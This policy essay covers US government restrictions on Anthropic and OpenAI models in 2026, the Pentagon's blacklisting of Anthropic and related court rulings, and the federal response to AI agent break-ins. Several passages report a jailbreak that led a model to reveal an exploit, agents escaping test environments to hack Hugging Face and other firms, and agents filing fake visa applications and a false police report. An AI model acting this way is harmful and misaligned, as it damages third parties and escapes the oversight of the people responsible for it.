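Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy and described its terms in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted by News Times. Anthropic needed a licence before letting any foreign national anywhere in the world use either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff, but not permanent residents. Lutnick did not explain why the requirement was necessary.

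The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

Sacks, the former AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the directive. He said officials imposed the export control as a last resort, after Anthropic refused their request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). Officials also worried that Russian or Chinese intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to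 launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

A short pause makes sense if a model can find flaws that attackers could not otherwise find, because the pause gives defenders time to fix them. But Anthropic denied that Fable 5 had shown this ability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the flaws it had found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

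Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reached it too. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the case for an emergency ban looks weak, though other agencies may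 have had evidence they could not publish.

The two sides negotiated for more than two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. 9to5Mac reports that, in exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use.

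### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

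Lutnick's letter formally left Americans free to use the models. But Anthropic had a very large number of online users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Every foreigner it missed could have exposed it to penalties, so the only safe course was to cut off all users. The department could thus take a product off the American market, although Congress had never given it power to license AI models for domestic use. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and chose an export rule for that reason.

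The shutdown took only hours because the models' weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. No letter could have recalled published weights.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access alone to a technology did not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country.

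The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues that this reasoning is strained, because the export rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code from the program.

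Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and considers the legal framework at least plausible. A model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a hacking tool. But that would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

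The department had itself rescinded a better legal tool in 2025, a rule that would have capped chip exports and created a control category for model weights.

### What the companies could have challenged

Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. A lawsuit would have been harder than an ordinary challenge to an agency's decision because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the First Amendment. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) doubted that the directive would survive a court challenge, because of its improvised legal basis and the executive order Trump had just signed.

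Negotiating was probably a quicker way to get the model back online than suing, even if Anthropic thought it would win. Even a strong case takes time, and Anthropic lost customers every week the model was offline. The company also expected to release more models and would have needed the same officials' goodwill each time.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5, did sue. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to void the directive, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company's main claim was that the directive went beyond what the export control statute allows. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Because he did so before the court ruled, the government can issue a similar order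 again.

OpenAI had still less to challenge, because the government never gave it an order.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

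OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 organisations access to Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and to the two cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's engineers answered its questions in Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval. The public release followed on 9 July.

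| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| When it came | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the models at first | Nobody | About 20 approved partners |
| How long the public waited | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days for GPT-5.6 |

### Accommodation, retaliation or security

These restrictions are good evidence against the claim that the government will always accommodate a frontier AI company. Neither company could keep its models on the market that month, despite its wealth. Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion, and it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's president and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's main super PAC nine months earlier.

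OpenAI's case is the better test, even though its restriction was milder, because OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did and still had to wait. Officials already disliked Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models, so its case doesn't show whether they would also restrain a company they favoured.

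OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public only a couple of weeks after the preview, as chief executive Sam Altman had told employees he hoped it would. On the day of the release, Altman confirmed that he was still discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI with the administration. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a report that the company was considering a 5 per cent stake. Nobody has shown that these talks influenced the approval, but a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to approve the company's next model.

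Officials were most likely alarmed about hacking when they issued the directive to Anthropic, and readier to use a harsh measure against a company they disliked. Some critics suspected retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, and models that could reproduce the disputed results stayed on sale throughout. But a grudge against Anthropic doesn't easily explain why the administration restricted OpenAI two weeks later over similar abilities. Dislike also isn't the only possible reason Anthropic was treated more harshly. Its models were already public and, by the government's account, the company had refused a request to act, whereas OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance.

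Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's AI models compete with Anthropic's, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sabotage is an unlikely motive because Amazon stood to lose money from a long shutdown. However, a rival with no such investment could raise similar concerns in the future, and officials would need a reliable way to test them.

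Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the directive "baffling" in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026). He objected that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping America's best models from Britain and every other country. His point is strong because chips would help Chinese developers build models outside the reach of any American order, while Anthropic could monitor British customers' use of Fable 5 and cut off their access.

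### The power to stop a release and a rule-bound check

The June restrictions showed that the government can stop a release, but not that it has a rule-bound check, meaning one in which officials apply the same known standard to every company, give reasons that someone else can review, and match the remedy to the danger.

Lutnick's letter met none of these conditions. No published threshold existed, and Kessler confirmed that the departments that normally review export licences had not reviewed the letter, because the rules did not require them to. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether his department had measured all models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade it to lift the ban. After the OpenAI request, Lori Trahan,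 a House Democrat who had co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were choosing who could use new models without any law, process or oversight.

The difference matters for corruption because discretion is valuable to anyone who can influence the official who has it. Suppose two companies' models get the same score on a hacking test. If a public rule says that any model above a certain score must wait 30 days, an official who wants to favour one company has to falsify its score or break the rule, and either would leave evidence. If the official decides case by case, he can write to one company and not the other, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether he was doing a favour or making a judgement about security. He can also use this discretion to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

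The tests ordered on 2 June would set a classified threshold, so companies' rivals, journalists and most of the public could not check whether the NSA had applied it evenly. Congress could review the threshold in closed session if its committees pressed for access.

Discretion has some advantages. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, far faster than Congress could have passed a law or a court could have held a trial, and no fixed rule will anticipate every danger. But officials could still act quickly under a published standard and with remedies short of a total ban. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks both a trusted process for evaluating these models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. An official might, for instance, give a company 48 hours to block a particular misuse before suspending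 the whole service.

OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Anthropic went further, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures. In July, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the June order. He expected the government to write more rules on releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

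## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the courts

Fifteen weeks before the Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a contract term. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

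### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited both mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

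In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

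Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, although the first treated it as a danger.

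Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to make the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban applied to Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing to the military and, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), each owned at least a tenth of the company.

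### What the designations do

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws that differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
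| What the designation stops | Anthropic supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contractors using Claude in their work for the Pentagon |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force |

Suppose a contractor writes software for a Pentagon weapons system using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary licence. Government lawyers agreed that the first designation did not forbid this. The second designation might forbid it, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, because it can cover tools that a contractor uses but never delivers. A contractor that finds such a use has three business days to report it and ten to submit a plan for dealing with it. The contractor may still use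 Claude for its commercial customers.

Neither law allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government later conceded that he had no statutory authority to do so. The announcement still harmed Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

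### The Pentagon's argument

Officials argued that a private company should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces can carry out. Unlike Anthropic's directors, the president and Congress answer to voters for how the country fights. If every AI supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which model was behind each tool before relying on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Granting or refusing exceptions during an operation would give the company some control over it.

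The Pentagon also had a technical argument. A supplier with moral objections to some missions has a motive to train its next model to refuse them, and its customer might not find out until the model is in use. Nobody can inspect a trained model and list everything it will refuse to do, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

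The Pentagon could not have removed this risk by declining to buy Claude, because other contractors could build Claude into what they sold to the Pentagon. Michael made this point on CNBC in November, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon's suppliers develop weapons, so a tool they cannot use for that purpose is a risk to its supply chain. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

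This is a good argument for buying from someone else, and a reasonable one for keeping Claude out of weapons systems. It doesn't explain why Trump's order covered civilian agencies, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. It is also hard to reconcile with the e-mail Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote "I think we are very close here" about the contract they were still negotiating.

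### The case in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco it challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspended all three while the case continued. She thought they looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means. The injunction took effect on 2 April, and the next day the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

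Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Most of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

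The government replied that it would have blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and cleared it for sensitive work. Second, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever contract it signed. In that case, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have prevented the blacklisting, so the refusal could not fully explain it.

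The government's security case had also weakened by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence and relied instead on its loss of trust in Anthropic. Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier openly insisting on its terms is not an adversary.

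She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. By law, he had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but his six identical letters to them contained no such explanation. He also gave Anthropic no notice of his reasons and no chance to answer them. A response from Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before he acted.

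Lin ruled that the designation and both orders were unlawful, and that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation voided and to a permanent injunction. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. National Law Review's later *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* found no further action in her court after the permanent injunction.

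In early September Michael posted on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was legally correct, because Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation.

### The case in Washington

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend that second designation, and the judges refused on 8 April. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and had raised "substantial challenges", but they found little precedent to guide them and did not say which side was likely to win. In a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they instead weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon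 obtained AI while American forces were fighting Iran.

The judges agreed to speed up the case and heard argument on 19 May. They upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, more than four months later.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives. Katsas disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.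 The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute but rejected Anthropic's claims of retaliation and unfair procedure in this case, so two courts reached different answers about closely related decisions by the same official.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Republican presidents nominated all three judges, so the vote did not split along party lines. Trump nominated the two in the majority, and George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson.

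The majority's reading follows the statute's words closely but applies very widely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That is true of every AI developer, and all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. A defence secretary could use the same reasoning against OpenAI or Google, so in practice he can choose which of them to exclude.

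On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. In a brief quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he issued the formal findings.

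Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later the court had not decided whether to grant one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

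### Why retaliation is a different failure

The blacklisting is strong evidence that the government can act against a rich AI company. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic even though the company had powerful shareholders and a product the military valued. CNBC reported that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran even after the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic collapsed, so officials were willing to punish a company they still relied on.

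This does little to support the case for relying on government, however, because Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for keeping two limits on how the government could use its product, not for doing something harmful. People who believe elected officials should set those limits may think Anthropic should have given in. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract, as Amodei had offered to help it do, without trying to damage the company's other business.

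The size of the penalty matters because other companies were watching. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. A company that might have given up one contract over a safety concern has more reason to give in if refusing could cost that much. If it gives in quietly, there will be no lawsuit and the public may never learn what officials asked for. Justice Stevens raised the same concern about interest groups that threaten politicians with attack advertisements.

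Fear of retaliation may also explain some of the industry's political donations. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon that day. Amodei's explanation is an allegation, and Lin based her finding on Anthropic's public criticism, not its failure to support Trump. But if other executives believed him, some of them may have donated for protection. Samsung's lawyers made a similar argument about the payments to President Park's confidante. Companies that pay out of fear have not bought the government, but their payments still show officials that they can raise money by pressuring companies.

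Anthropic's strategic value limited its punishment. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Even though the second designation was still in force in November, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares that month, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government could hurt Anthropic but did not cripple it, at least while Lin's rulings blocked the broadest measures.

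Lin's first ruling came 27 days after the social media posts, much faster than anything in the Teapot Dome or Samsung cases. Trump and Hegseth had publicly announced the penalty and their reasons, so there was no need for a two-year search for hidden payments. The rest of the correction was slow and incomplete. The second designation had lasted more than eight months by late November, and Lin's injunction did not prevent the June export directive, which relied on a different power.

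Courts can also correct retaliation against a company more easily than leniency toward it. Anthropic had an obvious injury and could afford excellent lawyers, so it was in court within two weeks. When officials are lenient with a company, it has no reason to sue, and members of the public usually can't, as with the withdrawn reporting rule.

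## The federal response to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into outside organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in late July that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said on 30 July that some of its models had hacked into three companies. In September OpenAI reported that its models had also interacted with US government websites, including the Census Bureau's, but said they had not compromised any. By mid-October the public also knew that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website and sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing.

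Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI for damages, but no one could have forced federal officials to act. Their response is therefore fairly good evidence of how willing they were to restrain the companies.

### The White House accord

The Straits Times reported in August that the White House had first said it was monitoring the situation, and that Trump had said he was looking at controls on AI. On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secret rules. Keeping them private favoured the large developers at the meeting, because a company can't plan for rules it hasn't seen.

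By 14 September Trump had rejected calls for guardrails on AI. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, whose donations to Trump's super PAC were the largest from the AI industry in 2025, signed for OpenAI.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

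1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that any problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

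The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue over a broken public promise if it deceived customers. If a signatory advertised that an outside auditor had approved its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor who did a poor job, because the accord does not define a good audit.

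### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. It is a coordinating group led by officials who already held other federal posts. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo behind Anthropic's blacklisting. Trump wrote in a post quoted by Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) that the group would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff.

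The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should have in overseeing AI. Its charter requires it to review how companies report breaches and to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That wording suggests the plan is not to ask Congress for new powers.

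The Force made its first public demand after Anthropic's visa applications. It said that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delays, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. But it named no penalty, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the Force did not explain how anyone would monitor compliance. On 17 October Clayton told an interviewer that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". In the same interview, he gave the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the Force was still considering such a rule, its earlier demand probably had no legal basis.

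A reporting duty would also have limits, because companies can't report what they haven't noticed. One of the visa applications dated from May, but Anthropic did not detect the incidents until late September. Anthropic also has reason to be cautious about reporting its own failures to the Force, since that would give evidence to Michael, who has already tried to exclude it from government work. The Force could reduce this problem by promising not to use prompt reports against the companies that make them.

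The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend priorities. The memo is mostly about protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also covers "other unlawful conduct" by companies, but a prosecution over the break-ins would be difficult because the main federal hacking law generally requires proof that someone accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. A developer can say that none of its staff wanted the agent to do so.

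The task force also asked prosecutors around the country to tell it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. This could prevent duplicated work, but it gives political appointees in Washington an early chance to stop a case.

### What the FTC can compel

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Reports differ on when the inquiry began. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) says the agency launched it "earlier this year", while *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) says it began in the summer. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) says it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the break-ins did not prompt the inquiry, although it now covers them.

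On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. If a company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal judge to order it to, and a company that defies the order could be punished for contempt.

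Punishing a company for the break-ins themselves would require a lawsuit. The FTC could argue deception if, for example, a company had told customers its agents could not leave a test environment when its engineers knew they could. An unfairness claim would be harder, because the agency would have to show that the company's conduct caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The main victim in July was another company, and OpenAI said it had found no wider effects at four other services where its models had entered accounts. Even if the FTC won, the usual result would be an order governing future conduct, with fines only if the company violated it.

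In September, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. By early December, though, the FTC had announced no lawsuit or finding against either company over the incidents.

The inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack, without payment from the company. METR's records could help the FTC. But the White House accord relies on outside evaluators, and companies may be less willing to let them in if they expect the government to demand the evaluators' files.

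### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress tried to protect the FTC from presidents. The 1914 law that created it gave its five commissioners seven-year terms and let a president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump nevertheless dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that keeping them would be "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities".

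They sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that the Constitution lets a president remove subordinates at will, as The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. All that remains of the 1935 decision is a possible exception for agencies with no executive power. The FTC does not qualify because it investigates and sues companies.

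The president can now fire an FTC commissioner as easily as the head of the Commerce Department. Trump could end the AI inquiry by replacing the commissioners who run it, and no court could make their successors sue. He could also have the agency pursue a company he disliked. Courts would still decide whether that company had broken the law, but a long investigation is costly even if the company wins.

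The FTC had two Republican commissioners and no Democrats in early December, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, but Trump does not have to fill the other seats. The lack of Democrats matters because a dissenting commissioner can publish objections when the majority drops a case. If all the commissioners agree to drop one quietly, the public may never find out.

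Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the group as focused more on American leadership in the industry than on regulation. Suing OpenAI could therefore conflict with his role there.

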